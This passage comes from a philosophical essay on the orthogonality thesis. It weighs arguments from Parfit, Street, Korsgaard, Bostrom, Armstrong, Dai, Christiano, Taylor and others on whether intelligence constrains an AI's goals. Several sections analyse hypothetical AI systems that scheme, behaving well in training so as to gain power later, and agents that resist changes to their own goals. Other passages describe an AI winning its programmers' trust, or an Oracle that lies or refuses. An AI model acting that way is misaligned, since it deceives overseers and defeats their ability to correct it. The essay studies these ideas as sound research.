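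A realist can answer that a machine without genuine moral judgement lacks some knowledge, and so is less intelligent than it could be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, finds it odd that a machine would master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never apply it to its own goal. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. Arbital describes a machine that predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about morality. The machine fails to "understand" morality in some deeper sense, but this makes none of its other predictions worse. If such a machine is possible, the missing knowledge would not make it any less able to achieve what it cares about.

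### Future Tuesdays

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational. If he was right, Hume was wrong to think that only beliefs can be at fault, because this man has no false beliefs.

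Bentham's Bulldog concludes that a more rational mind would notice that the day of the week doesn't matter and would stop caring about it. But Parfit's example doesn't support this prediction. Parfit says that the man in the example ought to care about Tuesdays, not that he would if he thought for longer. The man already knows everything relevant. Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational, and says only that he could be excellent at prediction and planning, and therefore very intelligent, while lacking some sensitivity to reasons that full rationality might require.

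The philosopher Sharon Street went further, denying that there must be anything wrong with him. Street is a Humean constructivist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that on this view a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own values once they are consistent and coherent. Kantians such as Korsgaard think that everyone who does this will arrive at the same reasons, including moral ones. Street thinks that people who start far apart may stay far apart. She accepts that an "ideally coherent" Caligula, who values torturing people for fun above everything else, might have no reason to stop. Some philosophers regard this as a serious problem for the theory.

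Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that people call such eccentrics irrational because they haven't imagined them in enough detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes the two versions of the man she distinguishes, who make the same plans on Monday but differ on Tuesday.

| | On Monday | On Tuesday |
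|---|---|---|
| His indifference ends when Tuesday comes | Books agony for Tuesday | Tries to cancel the operation |
| His indifference lasts through Tuesday | Books agony for Tuesday | Goes through with it calmly |

The first row's man has preferences that conflict from one day to the next. On Monday he would pay to have the hospital doors locked, and on Tuesday he would pay to have them opened. The second row's man, whom Street calls Indy, is more coherent. Street supposes that some quirk of evolution makes him feel detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking on hot coals. Given this detachment, his choice of Tuesday no longer seems mad.

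The reply is that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy is detached from his pain on Tuesdays, the pain is less bad for him on those days, so it is sensible for him to avoid pain on Wednesdays. A choice between two options would test whether he cares about the suffering itself or the day it falls on. He can have intense suffering on Tuesday, after a machine tricks him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he doesn't feel detached, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he cared about the suffering all along. If he picks Tuesday, he really is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and he looks as irrational as ever.

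This is a good objection to Street's picture of Indy, but "looks as irrational as ever" is an intuition. It doesn't show that the man who picks Tuesday contradicts himself.

### Whether the eccentrics are possible or only described

Calling Caligula "ideally coherent" assumes the point in dispute. Korsgaard would say that valuing anything, even torture, commits him to valuing humanity, so his values are incoherent even if nobody has noticed. Street describes a man to whom this argument doesn't apply, but the description alone doesn't show that such a man is possible, just as the phrase "a general formula for fifth-degree equations" doesn't show that such a formula is possible.

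In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a gentler eccentric, a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in places such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. This man is a human version of the sand-counter. Rawls gave the right kind of detail by saying how the man earns a living, but he didn't explain how such a mind would work.

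A defender of orthogonality can show that Parfit's eccentric pattern of choice is possible by constructing a planner that follows it. Given a finite list of plans, the planner adds up the pain in each, leaving out any pain on a Tuesday, and chooses the plan with the lowest total. It would always book a painful operation for a Tuesday, and its preferences would be consistent because it ranks every plan by a single number. But the planner doesn't suffer, and some philosophers think that suffering partly consists in wanting the experience to stop. If they are right, nobody could suffer fully on a Tuesday and be indifferent to it at the time, so only a being that doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays could stay indifferent throughout the day. A goal about paperclips doesn't raise this problem, because it isn't about the agent's own feelings.

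Korsgaard can say that the planner doesn't value anything in her sense, since it never asks whether its goal gives it a reason. That seems fair, but it limits her argument to beings that do ask. It would then apply to artificial agents only if every highly capable agent had to ask that question. Müller and Cannon, who expect a general intelligence to question its own goal, need the same premise. This premise is a claim about what capable minds need in order to work, and Korsgaard's analysis of valuing doesn't support it.

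### How the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong

Bostrom wanted the orthogonality thesis to survive the failure of Hume's theory, and he described three ways in which it could.

- Some beliefs may motivate on their own, but an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them. A machine might feel some pull towards kindness and a much stronger pull towards paperclips.
- Such beliefs may be irresistible to anyone who has them, but an agent could be as intelligent as you like without acquiring them.
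- An agent could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires. A theory about how human beliefs produce human desires would then not apply to it.

Each of these would be enough, because the thesis needs only one suitable agent for each goal, so refuting Hume doesn't refute orthogonality. But each depends on an assumption. Bostrom writes that it "would suffice to assume" that an agent's desires could override its beliefs, and that assumption is open to challenge. A person can crave a drug more than anything, but a treatment that made her far more intelligent might also change the craving. Bentham's Bulldog raises a similar objection and adds that developers train AI systems instead of writing values into them, so nobody can simply install an overriding desire. That is a fair point about present methods, but it doesn't show that no possible agent has such a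 desire.

The second way conflicts most directly with the realist's view that a mind able to discover everything else would discover moral truth too. Bostrom suggests that fully comprehending moral facts might require a special faculty. A mind without it would be like a colour-blind physicist who knows all about wavelengths but has never seen red. This is coherent, but whether moral knowledge requires such a faculty depends on what moral knowledge is, which the theory of intelligence doesn't settle.

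### Gandhi's pill

The most common argument that an intelligent agent would keep its goal is about reflective stability, which means that an agent able to examine and rewrite itself would choose to leave its goal alone. Arbital's illustration is the pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent judges every option by how well it serves the agent's present goal.
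2. Changing its goal is one of the options.
3. An agent with a different goal would later act on that one, and would usually do less for the present one.
4. So the agent will usually refuse to change.

For a paperclip maximiser, a moral argument has no bearing on this choice, unless accepting the argument would somehow lead to more paperclips.

Bostrom lists several exceptions. Threats and bargains can make it worth changing a goal, as with the machine that wins its programmers' trust by coming to care about them. An agent may also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion. And a goal can take up too much storage. Suppose a paperclip maximiser keeps a long rule for counting half-melted paperclips, and the rule takes up memory it could use to make ten more paperclips. If the rule is likely to affect only one paperclip, the maximiser does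 better by deleting it.

The argument's first step assumes an agent that has a definite goal, knows what the goal is, and judges everything by it, including changes to the goal. The argument is sound for such an agent, which will keep its goal because doing so serves that goal. But it leaves open whether every highly capable agent is like this. People often are not. Bostrom notes that they seem happy to let their values drift, often perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. A commenter on an early draft of *General purpose intelligence* even doubts that human beings have goals at all, in the sense of a fixed ranking of clearly defined outcomes. They have habits and some vague ideals expressed in ordinary language, and it isn't clear what it would mean to preserve these while becoming much more intelligent. If capable minds usually start out that way, they might have to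 settle on a goal by reflection before they had one to protect.

That possibility doesn't by itself favour convergence. Another comment in the same discussion grants that some agents could care about features of their own goals and would rewrite themselves until they reached a stable arrangement. But agents could care about many different features, so there are probably many stable arrangements.

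### Armstrong's list

Armstrong approached the dispute from the other side, by asking what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. Part of his list came up with the super-agent that designs a real one. In full, it says that there is a goal G for which all of the following hold:

1. No efficient algorithm that could exist in the real world has goal G.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
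3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A human society with great resources and a strong motivation to achieve G could not do so.
5. The same is true of any society of aliens.
6. No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient real-world intelligence to follow G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one that did.

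One commenter objected that the items about human societies favour the critic, since very few goals would be acceptable to a society in the long run. Armstrong's published version answers this for the third item by suggesting that the motive could be a threat. Some powerful and truthful being might promise to reward the society if it designs the algorithm, destroy it if it fails, and never use the result. People could then work very hard on a goal they hated.

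In the draft, Armstrong concluded that we can treat the thesis as established in theory until someone produces such a G, with strong arguments that it meets these conditions. The published version omits this sentence. Armstrong also wrote in the draft that the paper would succeed if it forced people who think a smart enough AI would work out the right morality to argue for this instead of taking it as the default. They do owe an argument, so the omitted sentence served a reasonable purpose in a debate.

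But a burden of proof only determines who has to argue next. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecutor fails to make a case, but the acquittal doesn't prove innocence. Requiring critics to name an excluded goal is also too strict, because people can know that something exists without being able to produce it. John Nash proved that the first player in the board game Hex can always force a win, though his proof doesn't identify a winning move. A critic might similarly prove that intelligence excludes some goals without being able to say which. No critic has done this, so the thesis remains unrefuted, which is weaker than being established.

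Armstrong has a better argument against convergence in particular. Suppose that all superintelligent machines that people build end up with one of a few goals. Then designers with almost any other goal must fail to pass it on, even if they know about the danger and try everything they can think of to avoid it. If the machines converged on moral goals, for example, wicked designers who tried hard to build a machine that ignored morality would all end up with a moral one. Armstrong also asks why failed attempts should all lead to the same goals, when accidents and bugs usually produce varied results.

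He adds that denying the thesis means denying that anyone could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if people took various actions. Anyone with an Oracle could connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability with goal G. The AI would ask about each possible action and take the one that best served G, and the two together would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. The argument assumes that the Oracle will answer anyone. Someone who believes in convergence thinks that a system with that much understanding would come to care about what is right, and such a system might refuse to help, or lie. So the argument will mostly persuade people who already think that great predictive ability can exist without particular goals.

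### Philosophical ability

Korsgaard, Smith and the realists say what a fully rational agent would want. To apply this to powerful machines, they need a reason to think that a sufficiently capable agent would have to be rational in their sense. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested one in the comments on Armstrong's draft. Perhaps an agent can improve itself beyond a certain level only if it has "philosophical ability", the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to make precise, and this same ability reliably leads an agent to decide that some particular goal is the right one. Every agent above that level would then have that goal. Dai claimed only that we know too little about philosophy to rule this out.

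Armstrong answered that we also know too little to call convergence likely, and that he was trying to show it was very unlikely, not impossible. Dai replied that he gave it a higher probability than "very unlikely", and that the paper had hardly changed his mind. Many of the things Armstrong thought a critic would have to believe were what one would expect if Dai's suggestion were true. Armstrong then replaced "philosophical ability" with "mathematical ability". Hardly anyone would think that being good enough at mathematics gives an agent a particular goal, so he asked why philosophy should be different.

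Dai's answer was about decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. Suppose a very accurate predictor will study such an agent tomorrow, and will put a million dollars in a sealed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand dollars alone. Once the box is sealed, taking the thousand can't change what is inside, so the agent would take both and find the box empty. If the agent foresees this, it will rewrite itself today so that it leaves the thousand, because that causes the predictor to fill the box. But causal decision theory gives it no reason to leave the thousand when the predictor studied it before the rewrite. Dai thought the agent would then be stuck with this patched theory, while a human philosopher could ask which theory is correct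 and go on improving.

Dai observed that the known minds that can improve their decision theory by philosophical reasoning, such as humans, also tend to choose their goals that way, while simple maximisers do neither. One explanation is that both depend on a single ability. He added that philosophers dislike anything arbitrary, and that an ultimate philosopher might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary.

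A commenter asked how being less arbitrary in its goals would help an agent achieve the goal it already had. If it wouldn't help, an agent with a definite goal has no reason to become less arbitrary. Armstrong argued that mathematicians know some systems of axioms are worse than others, because they are contradictory, but that it doesn't follow that one system is best. He added that much progress in philosophy consists of working out what follows from assumptions, which doesn't favour any goal, and that all the progress he knew of was about making better decisions given a goal, not having better goals. Still, he conceded that Dai's argument was some small evidence for convergence.

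That seems about right. The correlation rests on very few kinds of mind, and humans are the only ones on one side of it. Dai himself said it would still be open whether philosophical agents with enough computing power would end up agreeing. But his suggestion has the right form, because it connects goals with an ability that an agent may need to become more powerful. Neither Korsgaard's argument nor moral realism does this on its own.

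### Goals that can exist but not last

Another commenter pointed out that critics don't have to accept Armstrong's whole list. They could say that a highly capable agent with a bad goal is possible but unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. If its values drifted even slightly, they would keep drifting until it reached the right ones. The first three items on the list, which say that nobody could design such an agent, would then be false. But a critic could still maintain that training and evolution would not produce one, because neither process is precise enough. The commenter noted that this would be enough for most practical purposes, since people could build a harmful superintelligence only on purpose, not through a bug or a lack of knowledge. Armstrong replied that he would secure the foundations first and then see whether he could include drift.

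So his list works well against the claim that capable agents can't have bad goals, but much less well against the claim that such goals don't last. Gandhi's pill is more relevant to the second claim. An agent that knows its goal has a reason to prevent drift, for example by keeping several copies of the goal and correcting any copy that differs from the rest. The critic would have to explain why such precautions fail to preserve a paperclip goal but work for the right values, or why the right values don't need them. Nobody in the discussion explained this. However, an agent can take these precautions only if it already has a clear goal and can inspect it.

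### When both views are consistent

Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a brilliant agent with a terrible goal, or in the claim that every brilliant agent anyone ever builds will be good. If both are consistent, then logic and the meanings of words don't rule out a terrible superintelligence, and the version of the opposing view that says they do is false.

Few opponents rely on that version. Kant thought a figure enclosed by two straight lines was impossible even though its concept contained no contradiction, and a realist can say the same about a superintelligence that understands everything and still wants only paperclips. Pointing out that the description is consistent doesn't answer this realist. But by the test of the consistent denial, the consistency of the realist's own view doesn't support it either. The same is true of the claim that bad goals are possible but unstable.

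The two views are not equally easy to refute, though, because their claims differ in scope. A single highly capable agent that knew all the moral arguments and still pursued a pointless goal would refute the view that intelligence guarantees good goals. But even a thousand well-behaved agents would not refute the orthogonality thesis, because their makers might have given them their good behaviour, and it would take further work to find out whether reason had contributed.

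## From possible to likely

If someone proved the weak form of the orthogonality thesis for machines that people could build, we would know that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but not how likely the next highly capable machine is to be one. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would be consistent with the proof.

This remains true when the proof covers many goals. If there are a million possible final goals besides kindness, one could give kindness a probability of 99.9999% and divide the remaining one in a million equally among the others, so that each gets one in a trillion. Every goal would still be possible, but nearly all capable agents would be kind. It would be equally consistent to give the 99.9999% to making paperclips instead.

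### Updating on a proof of possibility

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. To compare two hypotheses, we multiply the odds between them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Let G be some pointless and harmful goal, and consider two hypotheses:

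- Common: the next highly capable agent has a 1 in 2 chance of having goal G.
- Rare: the next highly capable agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of having goal G.

The next agent is a thousand times as likely to have goal G under Common as under Rare, but both hypotheses imply that a highly capable agent with G is possible. If we start by treating them as equally likely, our overall probability that the next agent has G is the average of the two probabilities, 25.025%. Suppose a philosopher then proves that such an agent is possible. That result had a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds between them stay even, and the overall probability stays at 25.025%.

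Observing agents, by contrast, would change the odds. If the next capable agent had G, the odds would shift to 1,000 to 1 in favour of Common. If the next ten all lacked it, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of Rare, assuming each agent was an independent draw.

The proof does matter to someone who takes seriously a third hypothesis, Impossible, which says that no highly capable agent can have G. Suppose we give Impossible 20% and the other two hypotheses 40% each. Eliminating Impossible then raises the overall probability from about 20% to about 25%. For someone who was 99% sure of Impossible and split the rest evenly, the probability rises a hundredfold, from about 0.25% to 25%. So a proof of possibility ought to make a large difference to anyone who was nearly certain that intelligence guarantees goodness. But it doesn't change the odds between Common and Rare, and people who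 worry about AI mostly want to know which of those is closer to the truth.

### The charge of equivocation

The 2022 essay whose author polled people about the thesis accuses its defenders of sliding between three claims:

1. Possibility: a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, so it will not necessarily be friendly.
2. Likelihood: there is a substantial chance that it will be unfriendly.
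3. Independence: intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, and because very few goals are compatible with human survival, AI is almost certain to be unfriendly.

The author calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a type of medieval castle. Its occupants lived in a courtyard, the bailey, and retreated to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. Similarly, a speaker might assert that AI will probably be hostile but, when challenged, defend only the claim that it could be.

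The essay finds wording in Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers that invites this, though it doesn't accuse either of them of doing it deliberately. When Armstrong writes that intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, he may mean that few combinations are impossible, but readers could easily take him to mean that intelligence is no evidence about goals. *General purpose intelligence* also concludes that we cannot rely on an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent. This sounds like a judgement about probability, since people rely on many uncertain things, such as ordinary economic patterns. Most of the paper, however, is about what could exist or be built.

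It is hard to tell how common the slide is. The essay's two small polls conflict, and in the one that favoured theoretical possibility, someone commented early on that the absence of any statistical relationship was clearly false, which may have discouraged others from choosing that option. Given this evidence, the author reasonably offers only a wide guess, that between 20% and 80% of the people in effective altruism who know the thesis take it to be about independence.

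The third claim also contains a gap that the essay doesn't dwell on. Even if intelligence and goals are independent, a given goal could be common or rare. For example, if 98% of agents at every level of intelligence are kind, then kindness is independent of intelligence, and 98% of superintelligences are kind. The conclusion that AI is almost certain to be unfriendly requires the separate premise that the process that produces agents spreads them thinly over an enormous range of goals, and supporting that premise requires evidence about the process.

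Some readers replied that people who work on AI risk already knew all this, and that published arguments for worry rely on more than orthogonality. One commenter quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky combines orthogonality with the premises that AIs with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and power, and that an AI's abilities might grow very quickly. The commenter objected that even together these premises show only that AI will not necessarily be safe. Cars could in principle be given any goals too, the commenter argued, but this has almost no bearing on the goals they will have. Another reader pointed out that the passage goes on to give more reasons the problem might be hard.

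A third reader thought that orthogonality and the drive for resources do make AI unfriendly "by default", in the sense that a random AI would probably be unfriendly. That is a reasonable definition, but nobody plans to build a random AI. Most developers badly want to avoid wiping out humanity, which the essay gives as perhaps the most important reason to expect capable machines to have better goals than randomly chosen ones. How much this desire helps depends on whether developers know how to act on it.

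Arbital's article states that the orthogonality thesis does not imply anything about whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a nice AI. It treats the practical claims as separate refinements, such as that the methods available to people are varied enough to produce both machines with good goals and machines with bad ones, and that at least one feasible method lets its users choose the goal. Reasoning about the space of possible designs cannot establish either claim. In the comments, Geraschenko complained that people defend a version of the thesis that is true but useless and then rely on one that is useful but implausible, perhaps without noticing the switch. This is the same charge of equivocation, and the remedy is to ask for evidence whenever someone uses the thesis to make a prediction.

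### Armstrong's Bayesian version

Near the end of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong proposed the Bayesian orthogonality thesis, a version that explicitly depends on what people know. The thesis is that, as far as we know now, if we could build superintelligent AIs at all, we could build them with more or less any goals, apart from the exceptions he had already made.

He expected this version to narrow as people learned how AI works in practice, what tasks it would do and what its designers would want. He thought the most important question was whether designers could give an AI the goals they intended. He predicted that by the eve of the first superintelligent AIs, the thesis would "have pretty much collapsed". People could still in theory build an AI with any goal, but they would expect particular goals, either those the designers wanted or specific mistakes.

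Armstrong's prediction assumes that there are facts about how people build machines that make some goals much more likely than others, and that nobody had discovered these facts in 2012. Not knowing which goals are likely doesn't mean that all goals are equally likely for now. If someone has bent a coin in a direction you don't know, you might bet at even odds on the first toss. But you shouldn't expect about 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, because the coin probably favours one side heavily.

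### The cost of a goal

The strong form bears more on likelihood than the weak form does, because people tend to build what takes fewer resources and training methods tend to arrive at solutions that are easy to find. If an agent that wanted paperclips needed a million times as much computing power as an equally able agent with a different goal, we would expect few paperclip agents.

Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as efficient as its rivals, and he gave it 99% confidence. Christiano responded with ways it might fail. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, and it could take constant effort to stop the ones that are good at spreading themselves from crowding out the ones that serve the agent's overall goal. An agent that only wanted to expand its own influence might save some of that effort. Or the best learning algorithms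 may work by optimising sensory input, in which case every agent with a goal about the outside world would have to devote a fixed share of its resources to redirecting those algorithms.

Christiano cared less about these examples than about the general point that nobody really understands such systems. In his view, the only robust argument for orthogonality is that intelligence and goals are probably orthogonal in agents with unlimited computing power, and that argument doesn't cover efficiency. Reasoning alone can therefore support only the part of the thesis that has least to do with efficiency.

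He also estimated how much a 5% loss would matter. In his model, two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction; its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.69. The difference between the two logarithms then has a standard deviation of about 0.98. A 5% handicap shifts that difference by only 0.05, so the handicapped project still wins about 48% of the time.

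| Efficiency compared with the rival | Chance of winning a single race |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 0.0001% | Practically zero |

Christiano gave only the 48% figure, and the others follow from the same model. He called a 5% loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. He was more bothered that people can easily convince themselves that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective, so he preferred a stricter standard than 95%. The table suggests that he was right to worry, since the outcome changes little if the true figure is 95% rather than 100%, but enormously if it is 0.0001% rather than 50%.

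Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* is about a different difficulty, keeping an agent's goal replaceable while it runs. An agent that might later receive any goal has to learn about everything that could matter to any goal. It also has to plan afresh each time, whereas an agent with one fixed task can work out a good policy once and then follow it. Early game-playing systems that learned entirely from reward worked in this second way. They learned only what affected their score, and nobody could recover from them the facts that a different goal would have required.

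Suppose that 1,000 features of the world matter to some goal or other, but only 20 matter to any particular goal. A specialist in paperclips must learn 20 features, and so must a specialist in water pumps. An agent that is ready for any goal must learn all 1,000, fifty times as many. Millidge accepts this distinction between specialists and flexible agents, and says that the essay concerns orthogonality "at runtime", not whether people could design an agent for any goal. So the argument is good evidence against expecting machines that can take on any goal they are given, but it doesn't count against the strong form unless some specialists turn out to be much harder to build than others.

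### Obliqueness

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has argued that some combinations of intelligence and goals really are cheaper than others. Taylor reads the strong form as a claim about the length of computer code:

length of the agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant.

If a given level of intelligence takes a million bits and the goal of making paperclips takes 1,000, the whole agent should take about 1,001,000 bits, plus whatever is needed to join the two parts. This reading connects the strong form with probability. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, an agent's probability is proportional to 2^(−length of intelligence) × 2^(−length of goal). One factor depends only on the intelligence and the other only on the goal, so the two are statistically independent. Goals still wouldn't be equally likely, since a goal of 100 bits would be 2^900 times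 as likely as one of 1,000 bits.

Taylor thinks the sum is wrong because the two parts overlap. A mind that uses a lot of abstract mathematics can describe a goal about mathematical beauty with concepts it already has. If this saves 800 of the goal's 1,000 bits, the goal is 2^800 times as likely in that mind as in one that has to spell everything out. Animals that can't do mathematics presumably don't care about mathematical beauty.

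The overlap also changes as a mind becomes more intelligent. People express their goals in terms of the things they believe exist, and physics has changed what educated people believe exists. A mind that thinks about desks and documents might naturally want paperclips. A much simpler mind couldn't have the concept of a paperclip, and a much more advanced one might find it an awkward way to categorize things. Taylor doubts that anyone will find a satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into a new picture of the world.

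Taylor also argues that behaviour often fails to separate beliefs from values. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and would pay £2 to stay dry in it will make the same decision about an umbrella as someone who thinks the chance is 25% and would pay £4, because both expect a benefit of £1. If intelligence changes beliefs, and there is no clear line between beliefs and values, it would be surprising if intelligence left values unchanged. Taylor considers this argument one of the weaker ones, and it does seem to need more support than a single decision can give, since the two people would pay different amounts for the umbrella after seeing a reliable forecast of rain.

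Taylor concludes that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same, a view called the obliqueness thesis. It rejects the strong form of orthogonality, and it also rejects convergence because the standard theory of rational choice does not restrict the utility function. Taylor accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. If the angle between intelligence and values is 90 degrees under independence and zero under convergence, Taylor's rough guess is 3 degrees and a commenter's is 60, though Taylor admits it is unclear what question the 3-degree guess answers.

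We cannot settle that difference by reasoning about code in general. We can know a priori that shared parts make the whole program shorter. But how much code a capable mind shares with any particular goal depends on how the mind works, and so does whether training favours short programs at all.

### Counting goals

Another way to argue from possibility to probability is to count the goals an AI could have. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described such an argument in a report on AI systems that might scheme, meaning that they behave well during training in order to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well while people are testing it. But an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. So there are "more" schemers that do well, and other things being equal, we should expect training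 to produce one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this argument in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by showing that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. They considered a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 different functions give the right answer on all 992 examples. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to the other problems. Counting them would lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but trained networks do learn to add.

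In an experiment the essay describes, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. These networks got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Many were close to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% right. So ordinary training can avoid a kind of network even when such networks are possible, extremely numerous and close to the one it finds.

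Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, according to which we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The trouble is that there are different ways to list the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, illustrates this with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw a circle, and inside it a triangle with three equal sides whose corners touch the circle. Then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means:

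- If we pick the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random radius, then a random point on it, and draw the line through that point at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats a different thing evenly, and the question gives no reason to prefer one. Similarly, we could pick a goal at random by choosing a random sentence, program or set of neural network settings, and we have no reason to expect the same answer from each. Treating goals as equally likely is therefore a guess that the process that produces them resembles one of these methods, and we can't know a priori whether it does.

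### Weighting goals by simplicity

Defenders of counting replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions, which is equivalent to giving simple functions more weight. A simple function gets more weight because it leaves more of the program free to vary. Among 20-bit programs, a function that takes 5 bits to specify can appear in 2^15 = 32,768 programs, while one that takes 15 bits can appear in only 2^5 = 32.

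The new count gives the right result for addition. A network that memorises has to store 992 answers at about 14 bits each, or around 14,000 bits in total. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it gets about 2^13,000 times as much weight as the memorising network. Memorising networks can answer the remaining problems in a huge number of ways, but each way takes further bits to specify, and the resulting loss of weight cancels the gain in numbers.

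Steven Byrnes replied in the comments on the AI Optimists essay that the new count still supports worry about goals. A program that reads its goal from whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness as the goal. A capable schemer also doesn't have to store the training answers, as the memoriser does, because it can work them out and give them for its own reasons. The parody about addition therefore fails as a refutation.

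But the reply itself assumes that the AI has a slot for goals, that it is already able to scheme, and that training favours goals roughly according to how many short programs would produce them. Byrnes said that counting provides negligible evidence for doom unless there are other reasons to think capable scheming is a serious possibility. He also granted that keeping track of both the truth and a cover story takes extra computation, which counts against schemers at least slightly. Belrose and Pope reject the idea of such a slot. They think that talk of an AI's goals summarises its behaviour, and that training shapes the behaviour directly.

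Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible value for its chance of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 60%. This objection seems right. When some possibilities are much more likely than others, we can't judge what is likely by counting them without the weights, and the argument is really about what training tends to produce.

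A defender can still claim that friendly goals are rare on every reasonable way of counting. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* made this claim, arguing that one would have to put a lot of very specific information into the weights to make friendliness common. The author replied with an example from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA strings that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet most of the organisms we know of that are this intelligent have legs, because evolution supplies very specific information. Training also supplies a lot of specific information, though not necessarily the kind we want.

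The same commenter gave some illustrative numbers, the first that came to mind. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might be 1 in 10^9999. It might be around 20% if developers start from a network trained on existing data, and 50% after they train it further. Nearly all the difference between these figures comes from facts about training. The two sides ended up fairly close. The author granted that a count is some evidence, and the commenter agreed that most of the case rests on other considerations.

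### Evolution and selection

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a reason to expect intelligence and values to develop together. Living things must keep repairing and feeding themselves or die, and natural selection has given them internal proxies for what helps them survive and reproduce. An animal that dislikes bitterness can spit out a bad berry without first being poisoned by it. The paper argues that such values also tell an intelligent creature what to pay attention to. A situation with only 300 yes-or-no features has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no mind can evaluate them all. The paper holds that an intelligence separate from values would have no way to decide which features are relevant, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

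The arithmetic is sound and shows that no finite agent can score every possible state of the world, but it doesn't show that only humane values can guide attention. If aliens paid someone for paperclips, that person would quickly learn to notice steel prices and ignore the weather, and a machine with the goal of making paperclips might learn the same shortcuts. The paper adds that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from human writing. This is a much better reason to expect a link between intelligence and human values in those systems, but it rests on facts about how people train them. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and a system can learn to describe a value without acting on it.

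Evidence from evolved minds is also ambiguous. All the highly intelligent creatures we knew of before AI had a common origin. Their shared values may be accidents of that origin, which an artificial mind would lack, or they may indicate that intelligence is hard to produce in any other way. The 2022 essay makes this point against Bostrom, who emphasised only the first possibility.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* expects that when machines compete, the winners will value intelligence itself, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Land. An agent devoted to paperclips would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed, go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and turn down changes to itself that would make it more competitive. Rivals that cared directly about becoming more capable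 would avoid these disadvantages. The essay doesn't expect the winners to be kind to people, so it doesn't support the hope that intelligence brings goodness.

A small handicap can matter a great deal under repeated selection. Suppose that 99% of a population of machines want paperclips and the rest want intelligence, and that the paperclip machines multiply 5% less in each round. After 100 rounds, they make up about 37% of the population, and after 200 rounds about 0.3%. The same handicap hardly mattered in Christiano's single race. But this calculation needs several premises, and only one of them is a priori.

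| Premise of the selection argument | How anyone could know it |
|---|---|
| If copies inherit their goals, and agents with some goals multiply faster, those goals become more common | A priori, by arithmetic |
| Capable machines will copy themselves, pass on their goals and compete for many rounds | Evidence about how people use and control them |
| Wanting paperclips makes a machine less competitive than wanting intelligence | Evidence about how capable machines work |
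| No machine or government will end the competition early | Evidence about politics and technology |

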